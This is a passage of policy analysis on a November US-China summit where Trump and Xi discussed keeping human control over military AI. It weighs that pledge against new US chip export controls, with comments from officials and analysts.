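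Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and establish the direct channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China's account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough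 (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

The agreement on military decisions appears to have no means of verification, and it is hard to see how either side could check it without access to the other's command systems. The most costly and visible American move of the week worked against cooperation. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in five other countries. The rules took effect on the day the leaders met, and China threatened countermeasures (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

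A Chinese official would give more weight to the chip rules, which cost American sellers money, than to the friendly words. A country that wants a safe agreement may still impose export controls so that it can negotiate from a stronger position. But the controls raise Beijing's estimate of what it would lose by holding back alone, and Osgood advised against mixing threats with the early concessions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly all that the relationship allows, though he expects talks to help both governments understand the risks.
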